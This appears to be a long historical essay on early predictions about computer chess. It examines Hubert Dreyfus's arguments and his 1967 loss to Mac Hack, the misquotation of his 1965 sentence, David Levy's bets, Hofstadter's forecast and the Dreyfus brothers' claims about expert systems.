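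Papert wrote that there was "nothing but muddle" in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. Dreyfus had identified a real difference, since a checkers player has fewer moves to choose from, but it is only a difference of number. Without pruning, a program that can examine N positions in a game with b moves at each turn sees about log N / log b plies ahead. With the 26,000 alternatives that Mac Hack considered, that comes to three plies if b is 30 and about nine if b is 3. The formula has no threshold that separates one kind of game from another, and N depends on the machine.

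Dreyfus answered that exponential growth turns a difference of degree into a difference of kind in practice. That may be true for a given computer, but the boundary moves whenever someone builds a faster one.

### Faster machines and the "point of saturation"

When Dreyfus wrote that programs could not work chess out, he usually referred to "present-day computers." That qualification made his claims true, but he did not estimate what a computer a thousand or a million times faster might do. He asked instead whether the field's difficulty was like that of approaching the speed of light, where each further gain takes more energy than the last, or like that of climbing a tree to reach the moon, where a different method is needed more than greater effort. He leaned toward the second comparison.

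In 1972, Dreyfus wrote that to get past what he called the present stagnation in tasks like chess, programs would need some crude way of taking in the whole board before calculating, comparable to a master's sense of promising and threatening areas. He thought specific long-range objectives would also help, but he did not ask for more speed.

Dreyfus did think computers could be useful as assistants, and wrote in 1965 that a player who zeroed in on an interesting area himself, and then had a machine count out the alternatives, "would be a formidable opponent." According to Dreyfus, when the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider supported the general idea of such cooperation between people and machines at a RAND meeting in 1966, Papert protested "vehemently against crediting Dreyfus with any good."

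The 1972 introduction contains Dreyfus's most specific forecast about a chess program. He wrote that Greenblatt had gradually improved Mac Hack, but that it "seems to have reached a point of saturation." It had lost every tournament game it played in the previous two years and no longer got any publicity. Dreyfus added, "Given the limitations of digital computers, this is just what one would expect."

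This may well be right about one program. Dreyfus cited Samuel's explanation for the lack of progress, which was that programmers kept adding specific chess knowledge to the part that selected plausible moves until it became an unmanageable collection of special cases. That could plausibly limit a program that depends on choosing well before it searches. It is much weaker evidence about digital computers in general, since two years of bad results could have several causes, including the machine's speed and how much attention Greenblatt could give the program. Dreyfus also did not say at what level chess programs would stop improving. He estimated that the best program in 1972 was a class C amateur, and a digital machine earned the title of US master eleven years later.

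Dreyfus expected chess programs to reach a ceiling because the number of alternatives grows exponentially with search depth. Mac Hack examined 26,000 alternatives in 15 minutes, or about 29 a second. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would examine 180 billion in the same time, about seven million times as many. If each extra ply multiplies the work by six, as Hsu and colleagues found with Deep Thought, that increase adds almost nine plies. This comparison is rough because Mac Hack searched selectively and its tree grew at a different rate. Each extra ply takes much more computation, as Dreyfus said, but exponential growth sets no limit on depth as long as computers keep getting faster.

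### The premise that fails

Dreyfus's argument depends on a premise he shared with Simon, that a program has to decide which moves are relevant before it looks at them. If so, the program needs either a human sense of relevance or rules that can replace one, and Dreyfus had plausible reasons to doubt that anyone would find the rules. But a full-width program does not make this decision, because it examines the queen sacrifice along with every other move and evaluates the sacrifice by the positions that follow. Alpha-beta pruning does skip moves, but only those that cannot change the result, so a bad guess about which moves look promising only slows the program down.

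Dreyfus observed in a footnote to his 1965 paper that programs without heuristics had proved equal or superior to programs with them wherever anyone had compared the two, including in chess. The chess comparison was thin. It rested on his judgment that the Los Alamos program, which examined every move on a reduced board, was about as good as Bernstein's selective program on a full one. Still, if selecting the right moves was essential to playing well, he should have expected the selective programs to do better. He used the observation to criticize Simon's faith in heuristics, and did not consider that the programs without heuristics might keep improving.

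In 1968 Papert accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how one particular algorithm could work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. The charge is fair in the case of chess. Dreyfus showed that a program would have great difficulty imitating the way a master finds a move, and concluded that it would have great difficulty finding the move by any method.

Dreyfus's forecast is partly excusable, because full-width search was hopeless on the computers of 1965, and Shannon, who knew far more about them, had also expected it to be weak. But Dreyfus said that the remedy was a different sort of computer, not just a faster one, and Deep Blue was a digital computer that calculated much faster than its predecessors.

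His second assumption, that evaluating a position the way people do requires human awareness, also turned out to be too strong. Programs that beat masters still relied on an evaluation function, and programmers took many of its features from what strong players had told them. The programs had no awareness of the whole board, but they could beat masters by applying these features millions of times to positions several moves ahead.

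### Human players and Simon's claim to simulate them

Much of what Dreyfus wrote about people may still be true even though his forecast was wrong. The program that won in 1997 examined billions of positions for each move, so its victory is not evidence that a master who consciously examines a hundred is unconsciously examining billions. De Groot's finding that strong players take in a position very quickly and in large units also still holds, and any account of human chess has to explain how they do it.

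Herbert Simon had claimed to explain human thinking as well as predicting that a computer would become chess champion. In 1962 he and Peter Simon published a program that found difficult mating combinations, and they concluded that expert players find combinations because their mental "programs" contain powerful selective heuristics. Dreyfus pointed out that their program considered only lines in which the attacker keeps giving check. Each check leaves the opponent few legal replies, so the search stays small. He thought the evidence supported their conclusion for certain endgame situations at most, and didn't justify extending it to chess in general. His objection is sound, and later improvements in playing strength don't refute it.

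Dreyfus himself distinguished "cognitive simulation," the attempt to reproduce the steps by which people think, from "artificial intelligence" in a narrow sense, the attempt to get intelligent behavior by any method that works. He also accepted that a machine might replace people at some tasks, such as exploring planets, without working as they do. Chess would have been another good example. Yet he judged chess programs by whether they worked the way people think, and then drew conclusions about what they could achieve by any method.

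Dreyfus's positive account of human play is less well supported than his criticism of Simon. A player who says "I notice" reports what he became aware of, but can't report how his brain brought it to his attention. The transcript therefore doesn't show whether the unconscious process follows rules. De Groot's tests show that masters see patterns, but not whether they do so by unconsciously following rules.

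The dilemma about unconscious counting also became harder to maintain. In 1965 and 1972, Dreyfus had asked why, if the player was counting unconsciously, the best move did not just pop into his consciousness. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he adopted his brother Stuart's account of how people acquire skills, in which a chess grandmaster sees the issues in a position almost immediately and the right response "just pops into his or her head." Dreyfus attributed this to long experience and saw no reason to think that rules played any part. But his original question assumed that good moves do not arrive this way, and by his later account the best players' moves often do.

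## The 1967 game against Mac Hack and the dispute over what Dreyfus had predicted

Dreyfus was a weak chess player, and in 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack. Many people in artificial intelligence thought the result refuted a forecast he had made. Dreyfus answered that he had never made it, and the dispute was largely about one sentence in his 1965 paper.

### Greenblatt's program

Richard Greenblatt, who wrote most of Mac Hack, was a strong amateur player and a programmer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. *The Greenblatt Chess Program* (Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker, 1967) dates the start of the work to mid-November 1966. According to billwall's *MacHack Attack*, a history posted on a chess website, Greenblatt's adviser Marvin Minsky had told him there was little hope of progress in chess software. Minsky was one of the researchers whose optimism Dreyfus attacked, but the two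 may have disagreed less about chess than their public quarrel suggests.

The program ran on a PDP-6, a room-sized computer that carried out about 225,000 instructions a second. CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, an article based partly on interviews with Greenblatt, says the computer had only 16K of memory at the time of the first two tournaments and the program took up nearly all of it. By billwall's figures, Mac Hack examined about ten positions a second, which left more than 20,000 instructions for each one, enough to analyze it in some detail. According to Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, Greenblatt added fifty rules of thumb from his own knowledge of chess to an earlier MIT program by Alan Kotok.

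Mac Hack searched only the moves chosen by its plausible move generator, which kept 15 at the first ply, 15 at the second, 9 at the third and 9 at the fourth. A five-ply search covered a tree of 127,575 lines, which implies 7 moves at the fifth ply. With about 30 legal moves in each position, a full-width search to the same depth would cover some 24 million lines, about 190 times as many. At ten positions a second, even the smaller tree would take three and a half hours, but alpha-beta pruning made it manageable. If the best move always came first, the program would have to score only 1,079 final positions (15 × 9 × 7 + 15 × 9 − 1), which takes under two minutes.

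Greenblatt also gave the program a table of positions it had already scored. The same moves in a different order often lead to the same position, and the table saved the program from scoring it again. *Computer Chess and Search* ranks Mac Hack above all earlier programs and most casual players.

In January 1967 Mac Hack became the first program to play people in a tournament. Laboratory members took a 60-pound teletype across Boston in a taxi and connected it to the computer by telephone. The program lost its first game, to the national master Carl Wagner, in 55 moves. It finished the weekend with four losses and a draw, and a newspaper ran the headline "MIT Computer Loses to Human in Chess." Its provisional rating was 1239, which put it in class D, the level of a strong social player.

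Mac Hack did better in the spring, when it beat a player rated 1510 and won a class D trophy. Kuck (1968), in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, called it the first program to play a creditable amateur tournament game. According to billwall, by the end of 1967 it had 3 wins, 3 draws and 12 losses in tournaments and a rating of 1493, close to the average for American tournament players. CASTAC mentions a peak of 1820, but that was a performance rating, an estimate from a small number of results.

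### The game

Seymour Papert, the MIT researcher who wrote the hostile reply to Dreyfus, invited him to play at the laboratory, and Dreyfus accepted. A game file from Wolfram, the software company, is dated 22 September 1967, but CASTAC's account seems to place the visit before the January tournament. The date matters somewhat because Mac Hack improved by about 250 rating points during the year. If the file is right, Dreyfus played the stronger version, less than two months before Simon's deadline for a computer world champion.

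Dreyfus played White, chose the Giuoco Piano, an old and usually quiet opening, and lost in 37 moves, according to *Hubert Dreyfus*, a page in an online database of games. In Billwall's outline of the play, Dreyfus was already in trouble when he found a move that threatened to win the program's queen. The program's only escape was to keep giving check with that queen. Dreyfus had to respond to each check, so he had no time to capture it. The checks continued until the program's queen attacked his king and queen together, which let the program force an exchange of queens. It went on to checkmate Dreyfus's king in the middle of the board.

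Both sides made a serious mistake with a queen. Mac Hack let Dreyfus attack its queen when the program was winning, and Dreyfus attacked without making sure his own king and queen were safe from checks. His king also ended up in the middle of the board, where a king has no wall of pawns or board edge to shelter it while enemy pieces are still active.

A 1967 program could find this kind of escape because a series of checks keeps the search small. Dreyfus had made the same point about Simon's program for finding checkmates.

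Papert wrote that the machine won "effortlessly" and that he had seen Dreyfus "very roundly trounced." Herbert Simon, who watched the game, remembered it as "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers" ("woodpusher" is slang for a weak player). Simon had no reason to flatter Dreyfus, and his description fits the near loss of the black queen much better than Papert's.

Dreyfus later called himself a "rank amateur." A chess coach who annotated the game after Dreyfus died in 2017 thought even that was generous and described him as "simply a beginner" (*The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated*).

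### What he had written before the game

In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus quoted Newell, Shaw and Simon's verdict that chess programs were mediocre, then wrote the disputed sentence. It begins "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess" and ends by pointing out that the world championship was due in just two years.

On its own, the first half of the sentence is ambiguous. "No program can" may mean that no existing program can or that no program ever could. Papert noticed the "mild pun" and said it was unclear who had misread whom. The rest of the sentence makes it fairly clear that Dreyfus meant existing programs. "Still" refers to the time of writing, and the two years are what remained of Simon's ten-year forecast. Dreyfus was being sarcastic about the gap between the programs of 1965 and a championship due in 1967, which doesn't require any claim about what later programs would do.

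SIGART, a newsletter for researchers in artificial intelligence, reprinted the game with a phrase from Dreyfus's paper as its only comment. As Papert reproduced it, the phrase began with three dots in place of "Still" and stopped before the mention of the championship. These cuts removed the two parts of the sentence that tied it to 1965. Dreyfus rightly protested that the newsletter had misquoted him, because he had stated a fact and had not made a prediction.

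It is less certain that his factual claim was correct. The verdict he quoted was about three programs from the 1950s, and Kotok and his fellow students had finished their program in 1962 at MIT, where Dreyfus taught. The Computer History Museum credits it with beating amateurs, although billwall says only that it could beat beginners, and Greenblatt thought it was bad. Dreyfus was probably wrong in 1965 if an amateur is anyone who plays for pleasure, but probably right until 1967 if he meant a regular tournament player.

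The 1965 paper also contained real forecasts, which Dreyfus's complaint about the newsletter doesn't cover. He wrote that the difficulties researchers were having suggested that "the boundary is near," and that to remain so optimistic "borders on self-delusion." He also expected that significant progress in activities such as chess would have to wait for a different sort of computer. He didn't name a playing strength that programs would fail to reach, but a reader in 1965 would hardly have expected an ordinary digital computer to win a tournament trophy, even in class D, within two years. Mac Hack was evidence against that broader forecast even before it beat Dreyfus.

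### How the sentence became a prophecy

The first strong version of the prediction attributed to Dreyfus came from an admirer. In *The New Yorker* of 11 June 1966, Jacob R. Brackman listed Simon's four predictions and recommended "a lovely paper" by Dreyfus "which says computers can't, and won't." The Afflictor blog post *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game* reprints much of the item. Read strictly, "won't" may apply only to Simon's ten years, which Brackman mentioned in the next sentence, but "can't" is a stronger claim. Brackman explained that a computer cannot zero in on promising possibilities and can only count out alternatives, then told the story of the ten-year-old who had beaten a program. A casual reader would have concluded that Dreyfus had shown computers to be hopeless at chess.

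Alvin Toffler gave the other side's account in his best-selling *Future Shock*. Dreyfus complained in a note to his 1972 book that Toffler had interpreted him as saying that no computer would ever play even amateur chess. He called this a distortion and printed the 1965 passage in full. He also objected to the "glee" with which people had announced his defeat to the computer community, as if it had vindicated their earlier claims.

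Later accounts moved even further from what Dreyfus wrote. According to billwall, Dreyfus asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old. A 2020 CASTAC article, which calls him "Herbert," attributes to him the belief that a computer could not beat a human, "even a child." The child in both versions almost certainly comes from Dreyfus's story of a ten-year-old who beat one program, but the retellings turned that loss into a rule about all programs.

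| Who and when | What Dreyfus said, or what others attributed to him | Difference from the 1965 sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 | No program can yet play even amateur chess | None |
| Brackman, 1966 | Computers can't, and won't, do what Simon predicted | Adds a claim about ability to a report on progress |
| SIGART, after the game | "no chess program can play even amateur chess" | Omits the words that date it |
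| Toffler, as Dreyfus described him | No computer will ever play even amateur chess | Makes it permanent |
| billwall | No program could beat even a ten-year-old | Turns a past result into a limit |
| CASTAC, 2020 | A computer could not beat a human, even a child | Extends the limit to all human players |

The coach who annotated the game read the note correctly, as a claim that no program available in 1965 could beat an amateur. But the exaggerated versions, in which Dreyfus said that no machine could beat a child, make a better story because his own loss proves him wrong. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, later described Mac Hack as the program that "achieved notoriety by beating Hubert Dreyfus."

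### Papert's reply

Papert wrote his memo in January 1968 and marked it as a draft not for distribution. The section "Computers Can't Play Chess" has a subsection called "Nor Can Dreyfus," in which he told the story of the game and asked readers to excuse him for scoring a debating point. The rest of the discussion contains better arguments than the anecdote.

Papert didn't think that calling the sentence a statement of fact settled the dispute. People report facts for a reason, and Dreyfus had used this one to support his case that the field was stagnating. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have written it if he had known that a strong program was about to appear. He also asked whether, if a digital computer did something intelligent tomorrow, Dreyfus would say that his denial had been true when he made it. That question is fair when applied to the paper's general claims, which Dreyfus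 clearly meant to hold for the future, but less fair when applied to the sentence about amateur chess, which is explicitly dated.

He then tried to force Dreyfus to say whether Mac Hack was a "significant" development of the kind Dreyfus had ruled out. If it was not, because it was far from world champion, then the boundary that Dreyfus called near was above the level of most human players, and researchers who hoped only to match ordinary human ability would not be deluding themselves. If Mac Hack was significant, then Dreyfus had been wrong about chess, and he had used the same method to reach his conclusions about translation and pattern recognition.

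The second half of this dilemma is stronger, because Dreyfus had inferred a limit from a few years of slow progress, and the inference had failed in the one field where people could easily check the results. The first half is weaker, because Dreyfus was criticizing a forecast that a computer would be world champion by 1967. That forecast was too optimistic, however well programs did against ordinary players.

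Papert also thought the question of whether computers can play chess was poorly framed, because it asks for a yes or a no. "Some computers can play chess to some degree," he wrote, and the useful question was how well a given machine could play. Much of the quarrel over Dreyfus's sentence came from ignoring this. The program that lost to the ten-year-old had little more than the rules built in, and Mac Hack played at the level of a middling club player, yet both could "play chess."

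Papert complained that Dreyfus had never asked whether the early failures had ordinary causes, such as careless programming. Mac Hack was perhaps the first program that worked reliably enough for anyone to judge its chess. Its success within months, on an ordinary digital computer, supports Papert on this point.

Papert made his boldest use of the game when discussing what Dreyfus called uniquely human forms of information processing, such as marginal awareness and tolerance of ambiguity, which Dreyfus thought computers lacked. Papert wrote that Dreyfus had been free to use all of these at the chessboard and the machine had still played better. He considered it irrelevant that other people could beat the program, because he wanted only a counterexample to the idea that these human abilities guarantee better results. The game does provide one, but it does little damage to Dreyfus's account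 of chess skill, which concerned experienced players who recognize what matters in a position. A beginner has had little chance to learn this.

Papert accused Dreyfus in turn of trimming quotations. To show that people exaggerated what machines could do, Dreyfus had quoted Norbert Wiener, who said in 1959 that chess programs answered a master's moves with textbook moves into the middle of the game. Dreyfus left out the next sentence, in which Wiener admitted that when programs go wrong "they will go very wrong and commit absurdities." Dreyfus had complained when SIGART made the same kind of cut. In his 1972 book, he thanked Papert, among others, for help that made it harder to dismiss, but he again quoted Wiener without the missing sentence.

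### Dreyfus's answer

In the 1972 introduction, Dreyfus reported in one sentence that Mac Hack "did in fact beat the author, a rank amateur," and had also won a few tournament games. He conceded that it was a reasonably competent program and praised Greenblatt for making no predictions about it. He then returned to Simon's forecast, writing that the ten years were over and the best computer was still a class C amateur at most. This was accurate, since Mac Hack was rated 1493 at the end of 1967 and 1529 at the end of 1968, both in class C.

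Dreyfus's account of the surrounding events is less reliable. He suggested that researchers had produced a competent program because his 1965 paper had embarrassed them. Billwall says that Greenblatt began after reading an MIT memo on the limitations of computer chess, and that he already thought little of Kotok's program. Dreyfus also wrote that Mac Hack's limited success revived old hopes, and that Papert then "leaped in" to defend Simon's forecast as a reasonable statement of a possible near-term goal. But in his own note, Dreyfus dates Papert's remark to a RAND symposium on 7 November 1966. Greenblatt and his colleagues did not start work until the middle of that month, so Papert can't have been reacting to the program's success.

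Donald Michie, a leading British researcher, gave Dreyfus a better example when he wrote in October 1968 that "today machines can play chess at championship level." Mac Hack, the best-known program of the time, was rated about the same as an average American tournament player. Dreyfus could also cite Hearst, who had looked at Mac Hack's tournament results in 1967 and thought they gave de Groot no reason to revise his low opinion of chess programs. Mac Hack gained only 36 rating points in 1968, so Hearst's judgment still looked sound a year later.

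### What one game could show

A rough calculation with the Elo formula shows how little the result proved. Nobody knows what Dreyfus's rating would have been, but if it was 1000, around the bottom of the American classes, a program rated 1200 would have an expected score of 0.76 against him, and one rated 1500 would have 0.95. If these scores roughly equal the chances of winning, the stronger program is only about 1.25 times as likely to win. A program of world championship strength would score almost 1, so the win also does little to distinguish a program that strong from one rated 1500, a class C amateur's rating.

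The game therefore did not support Simon's forecast. To support it, a program would have had to do well against masters, and Mac Hack had lost to the only master it played in its first tournament. The game also could not show that Dreyfus's 1965 sentence was false when he wrote it, because Greenblatt had not yet begun his program.

Dreyfus's loss to Mac Hack became famous because of who he was. It did refute the claim that no computer could beat any adult human player, but others had attributed that claim to him, and testing it did not require his help. Mac Hack had beaten a stranger rated 1510 under tournament conditions that spring. That win and the class D trophy are much better evidence than his loss that a digital computer could play amateur chess. They are also the evidence against Dreyfus's actual forecast in 1965, that significant progress would need a new kind of machine.

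## Skeptical forecasts from 1968 to 1986: David Levy, Douglas Hofstadter and the Dreyfus brothers

In August 1968 David Levy, who taught programming at Glasgow University and won the Scottish chess championship that year, made a forecast and bet money on it. Unlike Dreyfus, he named a playing strength and a date, so anyone could check whether he was right.

### Levy's bet

Levy told the story of his bet in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). At a party during a workshop on machine intelligence in Edinburgh, he beat John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. In *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy described his answer as a politer version of "put your money where your mouth is." He offered to bet £500, more than half his yearly salary of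 £895, and didn't expect McCarthy to accept. But their host, Donald Michie, asked to take half the bet, and McCarthy took the other half. Levy would win if no program had beaten him in a match by the end of August 1978.

Levy was confident because he had easily beaten Kotok's MIT program a few weeks earlier. He thought McCarthy was a great expert on artificial intelligence who didn't realize "how much there is in chess." Euwe and de Groot relied on a theory of intuition, but Levy's forecast required only a judgment about how fast programs would improve over ten years.

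Papert wanted to bet on five years, but Levy said that would be unfair to Papert and accepted a £250 bet on the original ten. Ed Kozdrowicki, one of the programmers of the chess program COKO, added £250 in the early 1970s. Around 1974 Michie doubled his own stake, which brought the total to £1,250. Papert had accused Dreyfus of drawing conclusions too early, but his own five years would have been far too short. Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, put the best programs of 1974 just above 1600 on the American scale, about 600 points below a master.

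Later accounts sometimes enlarge the bet. According to ChessBase's *Computer chess history*, McCarthy and Michie predicted that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years. By Levy's account, McCarthy predicted only that a program would beat Levy, who was not yet an international master, the rank below grandmaster.

Levy's own forecast went well beyond his bet. In 1973 he speculated that no program would become an international master before the turn of the century, and wrote that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book." Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reprints the remark.

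### Doubts about the programs of the 1970s

Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who became a programmer, shared these doubts. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), he argued that the structure of the best programs could not be extended to master level. One of his reasons was the horizon effect. Levy later gave the example of a program that looks four moves ahead and is bound to lose a knight. If it gives up a pawn first, it delays the loss of the knight until just after the fourth move. The score for that line counts only the lost pawn, so the program gives up the pawn. It then faces the loss of the knight again, and may give up something else to delay it.

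Berliner had found a real weakness in programs that search a tree of moves and score the positions at the end, but he was wrong that it would keep them below master level. Belle, which worked this way, earned the title of US master ten years later. Every search stops at some ply, but a deeper search more often reveals a danger while the program can still avoid it.

The psychologist and chess master Eliot Hearst thought little of Mac Hack's results in 1967 and was no more impressed a decade later. In *Man and machine*, Hearst (1977) wrote that the programs of 1976 were "not much stronger than those of 1966." He noted that a skillful person usually becomes a master after five or six years of fairly serious play, whereas computers had been playing complete games since 1957. Simon had worried that the rules might bar computers from competition, but Hearst thought most tournament players would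 welcome one as "just another duffer."

The ratings largely support Hearst's description of slow progress up to the mid-1970s, but the slow period was ending just as he described it. Mac Hack had a rating of 1493 at the end of 1967, so on Levy's figures the best programs gained only about 16 points a year up to 1974. At that rate they would have reached master level around 2011. Levy's figures then rise to about 1850 in 1978 and 2203 in 1983, a gain of more than 60 points a year.

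### The match in Toronto

Levy saw no point in a formal match until 1977, when a program called Chess 4.5 "began doing well," as he put it in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. Its successor, Chess 4.6, won the world computer championship in Toronto that August, and Levy gave the commentary. Sixteen programs from eight countries competed before an overflow crowd, according to Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977).

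The deciding match began in the same city on 26 August 1978, five days before the deadline, and continued into September. Levy played Chess 4.7, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin that ran on a powerful mainframe in Minneapolis.

Levy had prepared a way of playing against computers. He checked each position for tactical tricks up to about seven moves deep, the range in which he thought the program was dangerous. Otherwise he made quiet moves whose purpose would become clear only far beyond the program's search depth. Michie, quoted in The Spectator (1989), said Levy described this style as "do nothing — but do it very well." Michie added that it did not work against human masters.

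Levy overdid his slow strategy in the first game, nearly lost, and drew. He won the next two. In the third game he aimed from the opening for a favorable ending, exchanged queens by move 20, and won with an advanced pawn on move 42, according to the moves in Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978*. In the fourth he chose an opening he knew to be unsound, to see how a sharp tactical game would go, and lost. He went back to his slow strategy in the fifth game and won, taking the match 3½ to 1½.

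Levy remembered the lost game as one in which the program "just killed" him in a sharp position. The moves only partly fit that description, because the players exchanged queens on move eight, when the program was a pawn ahead, and the game lasted until move 55. The program could evidently win a long game without queens if its opponent gave it a good start.

The score also suggests that the program was stronger than Levy thought. He put his own American rating at about 2510 and the program's at around 1850. From those ratings, the Elo formula predicts that he would score about 4.9 points in five games. He scored 3.5, which corresponds to a rating lead of only about 150 points. Five games are too few for a reliable estimate, and Levy took an unnecessary risk in one of them, but he would have fallen short of the predicted score even if he had won that game.

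McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid Levy. Kozdrowicki did not, according to a letter by Levy reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*. McCarthy wrote in a note with his check that he did not mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, and was sorry that brute force had produced all the real progress. Both McCarthy, the optimist, and Euwe, the pessimist, had assumed that a program would have to be intelligent to beat masters.

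### From "nonsense" to "absolutely sure"

In 1979 Christopher Evans interviewed Levy for the magazine Omni and asked him about the idea that a computer could one day be world champion. Levy said that ten years earlier he would have called it "nonsense", but that he was now "absolutely sure" a computer would "in due course" be an outstanding champion.

He traced the change to the first world computer championship, in Stockholm in 1974. He told the audience that he would be very surprised if an American program gave up a piece for a better position, and it then did. Programs did not normally give up a piece unless they could calculate a concrete return. But his main reason was that he thought computers might become a hundred thousand or a million times faster within a decade, and that "sheer force of computer power" would then wipe out the best players.

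Levy had not changed his opinion of how programs played. He still thought that good strategy required "a kind of undefinable sixth sense." His example was the former world champion Mikhail Tal, who once moved his king toward the center, where most players would have put it in the corner. Tal expected the king to be useful there in the ending, and he won that ending by a single move. Levy thought no amount of looking ahead could have found the king move. But he had stopped assuming that a program needed the sixth sense to win. He would have preferred a champion program that examined a few moves intelligently, but he no longer expected one.

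He overestimated how much faster computers would become, but his forecast about chess was right. He said the top programs of 1979 examined up to two million positions a move. Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion in three minutes, 18,000 times as many. That increase was much smaller than he had expected and took 18 years instead of ten, but it was enough to beat the world champion.

Levy also bet on whether computers could play a single type of ending, in which one side has a king, rook and pawn and the other has a king and rook. At a tournament in San Diego in 1974, he bet the programmers of the program CHAOS $100 that they could not teach it to play this ending correctly within a year. They had not started work on it when they paid him a year later. In 1977 he made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, one of the programmers of the Soviet program Kaissa. He lost within about a year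 and owed Arlazarov a case of Scotch.

Ken Thompson, who built Belle, also heard Levy talk about this ending in San Diego. He remembered Levy saying that computers could not play even simple endings "and they never will." Thompson went to his room and worked out that a computer could solve the ending by working backward one move at a time from positions that are already decided, instead of searching forward from each position. It could store the correct result for every arrangement of the five pieces, of which there are at most about 800 million (64 squares for each king and rook, and 48 for the pawn). Levy himself remembered a bet about one year. He may have said both, but only the one-year forecast came true.

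| When | Levy's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | No program will beat him in a match by August 1978 | Right |
| 1973 | No program will be an international master before 2000, and a computer champion is science fiction | Wrong about strength by 1988, and about the champion in 1997 |
| 1974 | The CHAOS programmers will not master the rook ending within a year | Right |
| 1977 | Arlazarov will not master it either | Wrong within about a year |
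| 1979 | No program will beat him in a match for another five years (a $1,000 bet) | Right |
| 1979 | A computer will in due course be an outstanding world champion | Right about strength from 1997 |
| 1984 | A program will beat a grandmaster in a tournament game by 1994 | Right in 1988 |

Levy won the 1979 bet by beating the program Cray Blitz four games to none in 1984. In 1989 he lost to Deep Thought by the same score, as he had predicted before the match.

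### Hofstadter's program that would rather talk about poetry

The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter published a very different forecast in 1979, the year of Levy's interview. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a prize-winning book about minds, mathematics and self-reference, he asked ten questions about artificial intelligence and answered them with what he called speculations. He warned that these were personal opinions and might change.

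Hofstadter answered "No" to the question of whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He wrote that there might be programs that could do so, but "they will not be exclusively chess players." They would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people. If asked to play, such a program might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

His reasoning has four steps:

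1. A program needs real intelligence to beat every human player.
2. Real intelligence depends on an ability to step back from a task and see it as a whole, which Hofstadter called jumping "out of the system."
3. Programmers cannot confine a program with this ability to the task they had in mind.
4. A program that could beat everyone would therefore do much else besides play chess, and would not always want to play.

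Hofstadter stated that real intelligence requires the ability to step back, and that a program with this ability would develop interests of its own. He took for granted that beating the best chess players requires real intelligence. His forecast depends on that assumption, and Deep Blue is the counterexample because it did nothing but play chess. Its victory does not show whether his other two claims are true, because Deep Blue did not have the ability to step back.

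Hofstadter's forecast allowed for a computer that could beat the best players, as long as it could do more than play chess. If the first program to beat the world champion had also been able to hold a conversation about poetry, Hofstadter would have been right, while Euwe and Smyslov would still have been wrong. His forecast would also have held if no program had ever beaten the champion. Only a win by a program that just played chess could refute it, and that happened in 1997. Quoting his "No" without the next sentence makes it look as if he forecast that a computer would never win.

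Hofstadter and Levy agreed in 1979 that chess programs did not think. Levy believed a program could become champion anyway, but Hofstadter believed that would require thinking, a view he had given up by 1996.

### The Dreyfus brothers on rules taken from experts

In the early 1980s Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a professor of operations research at Berkeley, turned to expert systems. Programmers built these by interviewing specialists, writing down their rules, and having a computer apply them. In *Mindless Machines*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1984) predicted, "No program using rules extracted from experts will ever surpass those experts."

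They based their argument on how people acquire skills. A new driver learns explicit rules, such as how far to stay behind the next car at a given speed. With practice he also starts using cues that nobody has put into words, such as the sound of the engine. Eventually he sees what a situation calls for without working it out, because it resembles one of tens of thousands he has met before. If someone then asks him for his rules, he has to fall back on the ones he learned as a beginner and no longer uses. They concluded that a computer applying these rules would beat beginners, since it is faster and makes fewer slips, but would not match the expert.

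The Dreyfuses were answering Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who believed that experts still follow their old rules unconsciously. As evidence against this view, the Dreyfuses cited Samuel's checkers program, which learned to beat Samuel but not the masters whose advice he had used. They also cited the medical program Internist-I, which missed 18 of 43 confirmed diagnoses, while hospital clinicians missed 15 and a committee of medical experts missed 8. These results support their claim about the best experts, though the program missed only three more diagnoses than the clinicians.

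On chess, the Dreyfus brothers relied on Levy. After beating Cray Blitz, he told the *Los Angeles Times* that a world champion's loss to a program was "a lot further away than I thought." He complained that most programmers were working "on the wrong lines" and should study how masters think. The Dreyfuses concluded that he had lost his optimism. But in November 1984, the month their article appeared, Levy wrote in *Creative Computing* that it could be "only a matter of time" before programs competed with world champions under tournament conditions. He gave programs ten years to beat a grandmaster in a tournament game, and one did so after four years.

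The article's subtitle said that computers don't think like experts "and never will," and the magazine profile *The Black Knight of AI* attributed to Hubert Dreyfus the view that computers will never be able to think. Both claims are about thinking, so a match result can't refute them. The sentence about surpassing experts, however, is about performance, and the brothers explicitly included chess grandmasters among the experts they meant.

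### The test with Julio Kaplan

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the Dreyfuses reported a small experiment on whether a strong player needs to calculate. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master-level player while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. The sums were meant to occupy the part of his mind that would otherwise analyze the position. The brothers reported that Kaplan still more than held his own over a series of games.

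The result is striking and fits de Groot's finding that masters take in a position within seconds, but the experiment is weak. It involved one player, and the brothers published no scores. Kaplan was the stronger player, so he should have had an advantage anyway. He also needed to play the same opponent at the same speed without the sums, because only that comparison could show how much the adding weakened his play. Adding numbers may also leave a player free to picture the next few moves.

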